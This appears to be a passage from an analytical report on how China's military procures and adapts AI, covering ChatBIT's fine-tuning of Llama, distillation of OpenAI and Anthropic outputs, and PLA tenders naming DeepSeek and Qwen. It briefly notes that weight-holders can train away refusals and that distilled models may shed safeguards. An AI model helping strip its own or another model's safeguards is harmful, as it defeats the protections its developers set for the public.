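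The top private supplier was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that the United States put on its Entity List of restricted organizations in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. Because iFlytek trains a large language model, Spark, iFlytek Digital comes closest among the leading private suppliers to being a model developer.

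PIESAT and JOUAV were also near the top. PIESAT processes satellite images, and its contracts included $572,622 for a data analysis and AI system and $222,111 for a drone training simulator. JOUAV makes drones, which accounted for most of its 12 contracts.

McFaul and colleagues do not name DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot or MiniMax among the suppliers they describe. These companies may still have won contracts, since the study profiles only a few of the 243 nontraditional vendors and none of the organizations with a single contract. Headquarters locations also give some reason to doubt that Alibaba and DeepSeek were repeat winners. Only five of the 338 repeat winners were based in Zhejiang, the home province of both companies, which McFaul and colleagues note is low for an AI hub.

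The typical private supplier is small and fairly new. Two-thirds of the 243 nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and more than 200 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount that shareholders have committed to invest. Some may well act as integrators for the frontier labs' models.

### What the PLA asks for

Award notices usually contain little about what a system is supposed to do, but tenders contain more. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from the same two years, focusing on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

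The requests vary widely. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages to make deepfakes. Others asked for software to recognize submarines from sonar data, predict the orbits of satellites, translate Ukrainian documents or identify people wearing masks. One order for a security system included over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

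Large language models would help with only some of this. They are well suited to translation, summarizing foreign news and studying people's online activity in order to influence them, and one request was for an LLM to do the last of these. But a sonar classifier or a face recognition camera needs a different, usually much smaller model, trained on specialized data that DeepSeek and Moonshot probably do not have. A small company with experience in the field may be a better supplier for these jobs than a frontier lab. The number of private firms with AI contracts is therefore a poor guide to the PLA's access to frontier AI.

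Most of the tenders had relatively small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months to deliver. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many prototypes without expecting each one to succeed. They also think the PLA publishes such specific requests, even on sensitive subjects, to reach companies outside the traditional defense industry.

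A tender shows what a unit wanted, not whether it got a working system. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 tenders would not give a success rate, because one project can produce several documents and some results never become public. The details are also hard to check, since the tenders are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues chose not to cite individual documents because of their sensitivity.

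### Did fusion policy bring private firms in?

Beijing has spent years trying to open defense work to private companies, and they now win a large number of AI contracts. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether this means the policy worked.

Of the nontraditional vendors, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, just as Xi was making fusion a national strategy, which is consistent with the policy having encouraged them. But those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies, and many of these firms would surely have existed without the policy. Some added AI to their products only later, once it looked like a growing market.

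Sichuan Tengden is the best single example of military-civil fusion working. A former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. It later sold the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. But its founder's background in the state arms industry and its government funding gave it advantages that an ordinary startup lacks.

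McFaul and colleagues also point out that nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on, while state-owned firms won 63 percent. They think this challenges the idea that state-owned firms face little competition. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the notices list only the three most competitive bids, which leaves out many losing bidders. Companies also choose which contracts to bid on, so private firms could win 61 percent of the small contracts they pursue while avoiding large ones they have no hope of winning.

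Testing the policy's effect would require data from before it began, but the CSET notices start in 2023. Kania and Laskai's 2 percent figure can't serve as a baseline because it measures the share of private high-tech companies that did defense work, not the share of contracts they won. Researchers could instead compare contract winners before and after a particular licensing reform, or compare provinces that carried out the reform at different times.

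### What still keeps private firms out

McFaul and colleagues conclude that private firms still face high barriers and that state-owned firms remain protected, especially in major weapons systems. The barriers include licensing and secrecy rules. Many tenders also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which Probasco and colleagues think shuts out innovative newcomers.

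They say the three-year rule has exceptions, citing PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023. The requests don't quite show this, because a PLA unit can buy a DeepSeek model from an integrator old enough to qualify, without DeepSeek itself qualifying as a bidder. DeepSeek and Moonshot both passed their third anniversaries in 2026, so the rule no longer excludes them.

Suppliers can also have trouble getting paid. At the end of 2025, the military, government bodies and state-owned companies owed PIESAT 939 million yuan (about $140 million), according to 中诚信国际's *航天宏图信息技术股份有限公司2026年度跟踪评级报告* (2026), a credit rating report. About 93 percent of the debt was more than a year old. The report does not separate out the PLA's share. A small supplier that depends on state customers may need a lot of cash to keep operating while it waits to be paid.

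### The corruption purges

PIESAT's larger problem was that the PLA had stopped buying from it. In July 2024 the army's logistics department suspended the company from bidding for any PLA contracts for goods, construction or services. According to PIESAT's announcement, the suspension was for suspected misconduct in a competition to supply portable drones. In November 2025 PIESAT learned that the ban would last until July 2027.

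PIESAT signed no military contracts in 2025. Its revenue fell by 72 percent, and by the end of the year its liabilities exceeded its assets. 中诚信国际 treats the suspension as the main reason for the fall in revenue, but it was not the only cause, as PIESAT had already lost money in 2023 and local governments were cutting their budgets. McFaul and colleagues, writing more than a year after the suspension, list PIESAT as a leading supplier without mentioning the suspension. A company that won contracts in 2023 and 2024 may not be selling anything to the PLA now.

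PIESAT was one target of a much wider crackdown. The Rocket Force banned 116 suppliers and 74 bid evaluators in five days, after an investigation into nine years of procurement, according to Wei's *PLA Rocket Force bans nearly 200 suppliers, evaluators after corruption investigation*. NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* reports that in August 2024 the Rocket Force also barred three universities for three years. One was Xi'an Jiaotong, the leading winner in Datenna's "intelligent combat" category.

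According to SecurityWeek, the threat intelligence group Natto Thoughts found that the PLA had also suspended or permanently barred more than a dozen leading cybersecurity vendors since 2024. The cases involved misconduct in bidding, not faulty products. Penalties range from a private warning to a public blacklist, and the most serious can mean a lifetime ban that extends to affiliated companies.

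The PLA suspended Aerospace Chenguang, a listed equipment maker, in May 2025 but reinstated it with a written warning about five weeks later, after the company appealed. The company did not describe its offense in its filing, so its suspension may have been shorter than PIESAT's three years simply because the offense was less serious.

The purges could help or hurt private firms. Removing corrupt officials and their favored suppliers might give outsiders a fairer chance, but the risk of a sudden ban makes the PLA a less attractive customer, particularly for a company that depends on it. So far there is little evidence for either effect. AI-related awards grew between 2023 and 2024, during the purges, but might have grown faster without them.

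The purges and the strong open-weight models that are now free to download may have changed the mix of suppliers, and award notices from 2025 and 2026 would help show whether it has changed. Award notices name the winning company but seldom the model it installed, so researchers would also need technical specifications and subcontracts to learn how much of this work relies on the frontier labs.

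## Military use of Llama and of outputs from American models

In journal articles, military researchers often name the models they use, unlike the PLA units that post award notices. Some used American models whose makers forbid military use or do not sell to China. They adapted Llama, Meta's family of language models, and trained their own models on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

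### ChatBIT

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* described it in June 2024 in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Two of the six Chinese researchers who wrote the paper worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Three were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, and one was at Minzu University.

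The researchers wanted a model to help analyze open-source intelligence, which is information from public sources such as news and websites. They found that existing language models invented too many facts to be reliable, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on these records.

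They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American researchers had made from the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four standard measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A correct answer in different words can therefore score badly. A small lead is also unsurprising, since ChatBIT had been trained on military dialogues and Vicuna on general conversation.

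The researchers also gave examples, including one that Sunny Cheung recounts in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), in which ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong. A few examples picked by the developers are weak evidence of how well a model works in general.

The claim that ChatBIT rivals GPT-4 is weaker still. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang 2024), a Reuters story that made the project widely known, reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The figure apparently comes from a blog post about Vicuna (Vicuna Team 2023). In March 2023 the Vicuna Team had GPT-4 grade several chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92 percent of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 itself was not graded, and the team called the evaluation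 "fun and non-scientific". ChatBIT's lead of two or three points over Vicuna on a different test cannot be converted into a percentage of GPT-4's ability.

There is no public evidence that the PLA ever put ChatBIT into service. Its makers did not say whether anyone was using it, and they listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as future uses to explore. According to Cheung, their own assessment was that it was ready to answer military questions and support operations.

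### Why Meta could not enforce its ban

Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first LLaMA. The paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B, so they probably used the first version.

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* for the first Llama model allowed only noncommercial research and banned "military purposes" and surveillance. The terms for Llama 2 permitted many commercial uses but still banned military ones. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized".

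Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company, like any publisher of open weights, cannot see how people use a downloaded model. ChatBIT became publicly known because its makers wrote a paper about it.

Even after the paper appeared, Meta had no practical way to stop the researchers from using the model. The first LLaMA license ends automatically when a user breaks its terms, but the user's copy of the model keeps working. Meta could sue, but the license sends disputes to courts in San Mateo County, California, which have little power over a PLA institute.

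A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) lists harms that such training was meant to reduce in Llama 2, such as terrorism, human trafficking and bad medical advice. The list does not include ordinary military work. Someone with the weights can also weaken or remove the refusals through further training.

Meta tried to restrict access to the first LLaMA by giving its weights only to researchers who applied, but the weights leaked online in March 2023. Meta made the Llama 2 weights much more widely available.

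Meta has since released an open model, Muse Glimmer, whose license does not ban military use, so a PLA unit could download it without violating its terms. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta published the model in August under the Apache 2.0 license.

### Was one old model irrelevant?

Meta responded to the ChatBIT story by calling the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant, according to *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024). It argued that China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology, and that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones.

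Meta was right that ChatBIT was unimpressive. The base model was more than a year old when the paper came out, and 13 billion weights was small even then. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 dialogues were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most language models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done the expensive training and fine-tuning needs far less data. The Vicuna Team fine-tuned its model on about 70,000 conversations for around $300. ChatBIT is better evidence of how cheaply a military lab can adapt someone else's model than of what the PLA's AI can do.

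"Single" was accurate for ChatBIT but not for Chinese military research as a whole. Cheung describes two other projects at state-owned arms makers:

- Researchers at AVIC, which makes military aircraft, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent.
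- An institute of NORINCO, which makes weapons for ground forces, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

These were also experiments, and neither shows that a Llama model reached a combat unit. In a broader assessment, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defense industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as several Chinese models.

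Meta's better argument is that the PLA had alternatives. In December 2024 researchers at an institute of CASIC, a state-owned missile maker, published a comparable project that used a model from the Chinese GLM family to extract people, events and relationships from open-source intelligence (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction*). If Meta had withdrawn Llama at that point, Chinese military researchers would probably have lost little. This was less clear in 2023, when fewer good Chinese models were available to download. The $1 trillion investment figure does not strengthen Meta's argument, because a country's total investment is not evidence of which models its military labs can use.

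Meta was also making the opposite case to Washington, that Llama was useful for military work. Three days after the Reuters story, it announced that American defense contractors would use Llama. Scale AI, for example, was adapting it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. If Llama was useful to American planners, it very likely had some use for Chinese planners too, although the Americans presumably had newer versions.

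### Copying from models that nobody can download

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, so a PLA lab can't download and fine-tune them as it did with Llama. It can still learn from their answers through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. With language models this typically works as follows:

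1. The researchers collect many examples of the task they care about, such as pieces of computer code that need a summary.
2. They send these to the stronger model, the "teacher", and save its answers, ideally including the reasoning behind them.
3. They throw out or correct the bad answers.
4. They train a smaller model, the "student", to produce similar answers.
5. They run the student on their own machines, without further help from the teacher.

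Researchers with military or security ties produced more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents concerning distillation, Reuters reported at the end of July 2026 (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, had analyzed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases.

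The total of 80 appears to include some ordinary uses of distillation to shrink a model, so it is not a count of projects that copied American models. The National University of Defense Technology, for instance, shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyze live video after losing its communications link. The Academy of Military Science did something similar with a model for recognizing targets at sea. Reuters does not name an American teacher model in either case or say how many of the papers used one.

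The clearest military example comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes the code as sensitive, but sending secret code to OpenAI would have exposed the kind of information the team wanted to protect. The method makes more sense if the team trained the Chinese model on harmless code and used it on secret code only after training.

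Reuters identifies the unit as one for military intelligence and cyber warfare. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force because its number begins with 96. The tool's possible uses depend on which is right, but in both accounts a PLA unit trained a model on OpenAI's outputs.

Two other examples are less directly military. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, to distill OpenAI's InstructGPT. They generated eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that could monitor and moderate social media.

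Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. But customers can hide their identity, and they keep any answers they saved before their account was closed. OpenAI's current terms prohibit using its outputs to develop competing models and require the company's approval for national security work. A legal scholar at Xiangtan University, whom Cheung cites, considers American companies' rules against distillation practically unenforceable because copyright protects expression but not a model's capabilities.

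### What the student learns

In distillation, the student model does not receive the teacher's weights, training data or training methods. CNAS (2026) divides a language model's training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns patterns and facts from enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to solve problems well, partly by imitating good solutions. A stronger model's saved answers can serve as these solutions, but the student still relies mainly on its own pre-training for general knowledge.

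Distillation works best for a narrow task. Researchers at Unit 96941 trained a model on GPT-3.5's answers to one kind of problem, summarizing code, and found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Because their model learned only this task from GPT-3.5, the result does not mean it is as good as GPT-3.5 at anything else.

Cheung thinks the most valuable thing to copy from a model is its reasoning, the series of steps by which it works through a difficult problem. These steps are expensive to teach from scratch, and a student model can learn more from them than from the final answer alone. But a small model that imitates the steps may not be able to apply them to an unfamiliar problem. It may also lack the original model's safeguards, as Anthropic warned. A military user may see this as an advantage.

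The student model also falls behind as the teacher improves, unless its makers collect new answers and train it again. By the time of the Reuters story, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were far from the best American models. Cheung points out that Chinese journals often take one to two years to publish, so the papers show the minimum the PLA could do by 2026. That caution is reasonable, but the delay also makes it impossible to tell whether military researchers still use American models as much. Most of the public-security projects that Cheung identified distilled Chinese models instead.

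If OpenAI and Anthropic can link suspicious accounts to Chinese institutions, their records of those accounts could show how common the practice is and which newer models it involves. Researchers would need other evidence, such as a maintenance contract or a user manual for a working system, to find out whether the PLA uses the results.

### Beijing's response

China rejects the American accusations about distillation, accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argues that American companies have done similar things. It was responding to the general dispute, in which Washington mostly accuses commercial developers such as Moonshot. Moonshot denies that it built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. China's foreign ministry and the PLA did not respond when Reuters asked about the military papers.

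Beijing reasonably argues that distillation is normal. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta made its Glimmer models by distilling its larger model, Muse Spark. But the American complaint is about taking outputs without authorization. Meta needed no outside permission to distill its own model, whereas Unit 96941 is unlikely to have had OpenAI's approval.

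### Access without fusion

ChatBIT is an example of the lowest level of access, the use of published or leaked weights. PLA researchers got Llama from an American company that had forbidden military use and had no part in Chinese fusion policy. A PLA unit's use of a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba is therefore not, by itself, evidence that fusion policy is working. The ChatBIT team did not need the policy to obtain Llama, though it did bring civilian and military researchers together, as the policy intends.

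Distillation is harder to place in the five levels, because the teacher model's weights stay private and the developer can cut off an account. But it requires only the service that the developer gives other customers. Neither method gives the PLA an unreleased model or the help of the people who built it, so we can't tell from these cases whether the PLA could get either from a Chinese company without taking over the company.

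## DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models in PLA tenders and research

By March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a PLA unit was requesting DeepSeek by name. Other units have since requested Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax. These requests are fairly easy to find, but their outcomes are much harder to trace. A unit may never buy the system it requested, or may buy it and shelve it after testing. Hardly any public evidence shows a Chinese language model in regular military service.

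### What units have asked for

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents on the PLA's procurement platform over about six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. They give no exact number, and because they don't explain how they chose the documents they read, their finding can't be used to estimate what share of the PLA's AI purchases involves DeepSeek.

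They call the number of military AI notices small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the platform posts every day. That daily figure is hard to believe. Datenna has about 850,000 records going back to 2020, and at that rate the platform would post that many in five weeks. Either Datenna has only a small fraction of the notices, or the 25,000 is a count of something else.

Reuters received the study early and did its own review in October 2025. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders Cheung and Lau had seen, so a cautious reader might treat a dozen as the confirmed number for that period.

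More examples came out in 2026. McFaul and Bresnick describe several in their April paper on American chips. The House committees' joint report cited others in November, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes five of them. The dated requests that name a Chinese model are:

| Date | Models named | What the unit wanted | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for a military office network that could be adapted for local use | IANS |
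| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui Province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, question answering, and analysis of flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for developing a command information system | IANS |
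| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access | IANS |
| July 2 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with writing and checking medical records and with clinical decisions | IANS |
| July 10 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

(IANS prints no year for the July notices. The order of its story suggests 2026.)

Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles, and a further one was for a DeepSeek model to use in propaganda and "psychological attack". McFaul and Bresnick do not give a date for either.

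DeepSeek is still named most often, but these notices also name other models, which was rare in the Reuters count. The unit that wanted help with medical records would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen, and the one that wanted AI agents named models from four developers. If PLA units regard these models as interchangeable, they have less reason to care whether any one company cooperates. Eight notices are too few to be sure of this, particularly because the researchers and committee staff picked them to make a point about American policy.

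The requests also vary in how close they are to combat. An office network and medical records are ordinary administration. The January 2026 request, despite its more alarming title, was for servers to support development work, so the command system was not yet finished. The May 2026 document was a request for comments, which a unit issues while it is still deciding what to buy.

### One cyber range or two?

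A cyber range is a closed network where people practice attacking and defending computers without touching real ones. The March 2025 notice from Anhui and the July 10 notice both concern a cyber range, name DeepSeek, and contain the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". They could describe the same project or two separate ones.

The shared wording makes a connection between the two notices likely. The Anhui unit may have failed to find a supplier the first time and tried again, or started a second phase. A different unit could also have copied the requirements from the earlier notice, or a company that hoped to win both contracts could have given both units the same draft. If the July notice was from 2025, it would have followed the first by only four months, a plausible gap between announcing a requirement and inviting bids.

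The available accounts don't establish whether the Anhui project and the July project are the same. McFaul and Bresnick give the Anhui project's title, "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System", but no project number. IANS gives neither a title nor a number for the July project, and does not name the buyer. Comparing the two original notices would probably settle the question. Until someone does, the two are best treated as one piece of evidence that the PLA wants language models for cyber training.

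According to IANS, the committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that public documents reveal little about China's offensive cyber capabilities.

### What the PLA has bought

Cheung and Lau report that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, and suggest that state-owned firms are more cautious and slower to adopt new technology. That private share is larger than the one CSET found for AI contracts in general in 2023 and 2024. However, Cheung and Lau do not give the number of contracts they counted or their total value. Setting up a free model on a customer's servers is also the kind of small, quick job that private suppliers were already winning.

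One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company in northern China. 100 Trust builds computers from Chinese parts, mainly Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. It is the only wholly private company in an official framework for replacing foreign information technology with domestic products, and it is eligible to do classified work. Its customers include the PLA, state-owned financial firms and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which makes rockets and missiles.

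Cheung and Lau put 100 Trust's defense contracts at tens of millions of renminbi, or several million dollars. It is unclear whether this figure is per contract or a total. Either way, the company does much more defense business than the typical private supplier in the CSET data, whose contracts averaged about $170,000.

These contracts were all for AI hardware. 100 Trust is therefore a good example of a private company that profits from the PLA's interest in DeepSeek, but a server that can run DeepSeek can also run Qwen, and neither developer necessarily receives any of the money. Cheung and Lau also infer from the contracts that traditional suppliers cannot meet the military's demand. This may be true, but 100 Trust could equally have won because it was cheaper, or because it already had the right certificates and a major customer nearby.

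There is less evidence about which software the PLA has bought. The best example in Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* is a defense contractor that claims to have provided the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. Recorded Future concludes from this that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work. It also warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work. The same incentive applies to the companies' claims about their customers.

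### What researchers have tested

Military and defense-industry researchers have written a great deal about DeepSeek, much of it about what the model might do. *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书*, a white paper on DeepSeek's military uses, is typical. Landship, an integrator that puts AI systems into military vehicles, published it in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. The company promises deep analysis of intelligence, sound battle plans and the identification of military sites in satellite images. DeepSeek's main models at the time, V3 and R1, could read only text, so a separate image model would have had to find the sites. The white paper is an advertisement, and it came out too early to reflect much experience.

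Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a conventional team of planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is odd because it implies that the planners would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, far less than real battle planning takes. The system handled more than 200 scenarios a second, so ordinary simulation software may have run most of them while DeepSeek set them up or explained the results. Comparing the quality of the plans would be a more useful test than counting scenarios.

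Some of the technical claims are also weak. One paper from the National University of Defense Technology claims that DeepSeek's design uses about 40 percent less energy in training than systems like GPT-4, with equal accuracy, and Cheung and Lau report that Chinese researchers consider such savings essential for running AI close to the battlefield. But a unit that downloads DeepSeek doesn't have to train it, so the relevant figure is how much power the model uses to answer a question. Another paper claims DeepSeek is about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and small enough to run on a drone. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and the full versions of V3 and R1 have 671 billion weights, far too many to run on a small drone. DeepSeek has released much smaller models that might fit, but they are less capable.

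Patents are a step further from use, since an applicant doesn't need a working system. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, applied in 2025 to patent a way of using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to respond to "low, slow, small" targets, meaning other drones and light aircraft. Reuters found about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognize and follow targets or fly in formation with little human help. Specialized models can do most of this, and Reuters names DeepSeek only in the Beihang case.

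One group of weapons designers seems to use DeepSeek at work. In May 2025 a senior figure at AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets, said his team was using it and praised its potential for aeronautical research. The designers work for a state-owned company, not the PLA, and their use of a chatbot for research does not show that it has been installed in an aircraft. Still, most of the papers offer less than this account of current use by a named person at a named institute.

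### What may be in service

The best-known supposed DeepSeek weapon is the P60, a military vehicle that Norinco unveiled in February 2025. Reuters reported that it was "powered by DeepSeek" and could carry out combat-support work by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. Norinco did not respond to questions about it.

The timing suggests DeepSeek had a limited part in the vehicle. Norinco could hardly have designed a self-driving system around R1 in the few weeks after its release, or around V3, which came out only a month earlier. A large language model is also a poor choice for steering, which requires reacting to camera and sensor data within a fraction of a second. DeepSeek could have been useful for turning a spoken order into a list of tasks or planning a route. Unveiling a vehicle doesn't mean the PLA has bought it, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents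 it reviewed had been built.

There is less reason to link the PLA's robot dogs to Chinese language models, though the two are often mentioned together. In November 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, the PLA issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters does not connect the tender to any language model and could not find out whether the dogs were delivered. Pictures in state media show that the PLA has used armed Unitree robot dogs in exercises, but a robot does not need a language model to walk or carry a gun.

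The firmest claim of regular use is FDD's report that military hospitals use DeepSeek. The July 2 request for help with medical records is consistent with that report. PLA Daily wrote in June 2026 that the military was rapidly bringing generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. That general remark is weak evidence of regular use, since it could cover anything from a few trials to daily use at every headquarters.

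McFaul and Bresnick overstate their evidence when they write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". Their examples are all requests, and elsewhere they use "experimenting", which is more accurate. As with the distilled models, a maintenance contract would be better evidence of deployment, because units seldom pay to maintain something they have stopped using. An acceptance report, or coverage of an exercise that identifies the software on screen, would also be better evidence.

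### Nvidia chips for Chinese models

The same Chinese model can run on American or Chinese chips, and PLA units have requested both kinds. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s to use with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. The United States had banned H100 exports to China since 2022. Two months later another buyer requested a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026.

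The two models in the May request have 70 billion and 32 billion weights, as the numbers in their names indicate. At the usual two bytes per weight, the larger model takes up about 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two or three would be enough to run it. The laboratory wanted 16, so it probably planned to train the models further, serve many users or run other heavy calculations.

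"DeepSeek-70B" is very likely a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. If so, the laboratory was asking for American chips to run an American model with Chinese improvements. A tender that names DeepSeek does not prove that the PLA has stopped depending on foreign technology.

Accounts differ on how much the PLA still relies on Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, and Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm that trend, though 100 Trust's contracts are consistent with it.

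But researchers with military ties have kept using Nvidia's chips. Over two years, academics at the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 the Rocket Force's engineering university applied to patent a system, trained on A100s, that finds targets in satellite or aerial images. Reuters could not determine whether the researchers had bought their chips before the 2022 ban. An Nvidia spokesman said that small quantities of old, second-hand products do not enable anything new. That is a fair point about a few A100s but less convincing about hundreds of requests.

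The complaint was still current in late 2026. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said in its annual report that the PLA was seeking advanced Nvidia chips because Chinese ones lagged behind, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). But Chinese developers have been making it easier to do without Nvidia chips. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026 with 744 billion weights, is compatible with Huawei chips, as CNAS (2026) notes. A PLA unit that only wants to run a finished model could manage with slower chips by waiting longer for answers or buying more chips, but training a large model on Chinese chips is harder.

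These requests are also weak evidence that the PLA may not have a claim on the developers' computing power. A laboratory entitled to use Alibaba's data centers would have less need to advertise for 16 chips. But work on a closed network requires machines on the premises, even if Alibaba is willing to cooperate.

### The PLA's own doubts

Chinese military researchers are less enthusiastic about language models than the vendors selling them. Cheung and Lau write that some powerful institutions support DeepSeek while others remain skeptical, and that even the supporters first want the PLA's own tests to confirm its claimed advantages.

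The most worrying complaint is that V3's answers are unstable. Researchers found that it sometimes gave high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy still preferred V3 for small unmanned vehicles because they considered R1 too big and V3 more compact. The two models are the same size, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. The experts may have had smaller versions in mind, or may have meant that V3 answers faster because it skips R1's long chain of reasoning. If they were mistaken, that suggests some PLA writing on DeepSeek comes from people who have not spent much time running it.

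Evaluations from defense research institutes had other problems:

- Response times fluctuated, which matters if a system has to react to an incoming aircraft.
- Results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress.
- The tests used small samples, so good scores could have been luck.

These problems are reasons to doubt the positive findings as well as the models. A claim that DeepSeek shortens planning time is weak if the researchers tested it on only a few cases and the model's answer to the same question changes from one day to the next.

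Some analysts also worry that open code could expose a system's workings, help an enemy manipulate it or lead to data leaks. Because the weights are published, an American laboratory can study the same model that a PLA unit has installed and look for inputs that make it fail. Running the model on a closed network helps prevent data leaks but does not stop this kind of study. Further training would change the PLA's copy, but weaknesses in the original could well remain. Supporters of DeepSeek have proposed safeguards, including watermarks to trace a model's outputs and stricter checks on who can log in.

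Recorded Future found similar unease in work published before DeepSeek became famous. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like technology could have "catastrophic consequences" in a command system. According to an earlier article from the academy, there was not enough suitable text to train a model for defense intelligence, partly because state secrets are difficult to use. DeepSeek's engineers could not solve that problem unless the PLA let them see the secrets, and taking over the company would not create more text.

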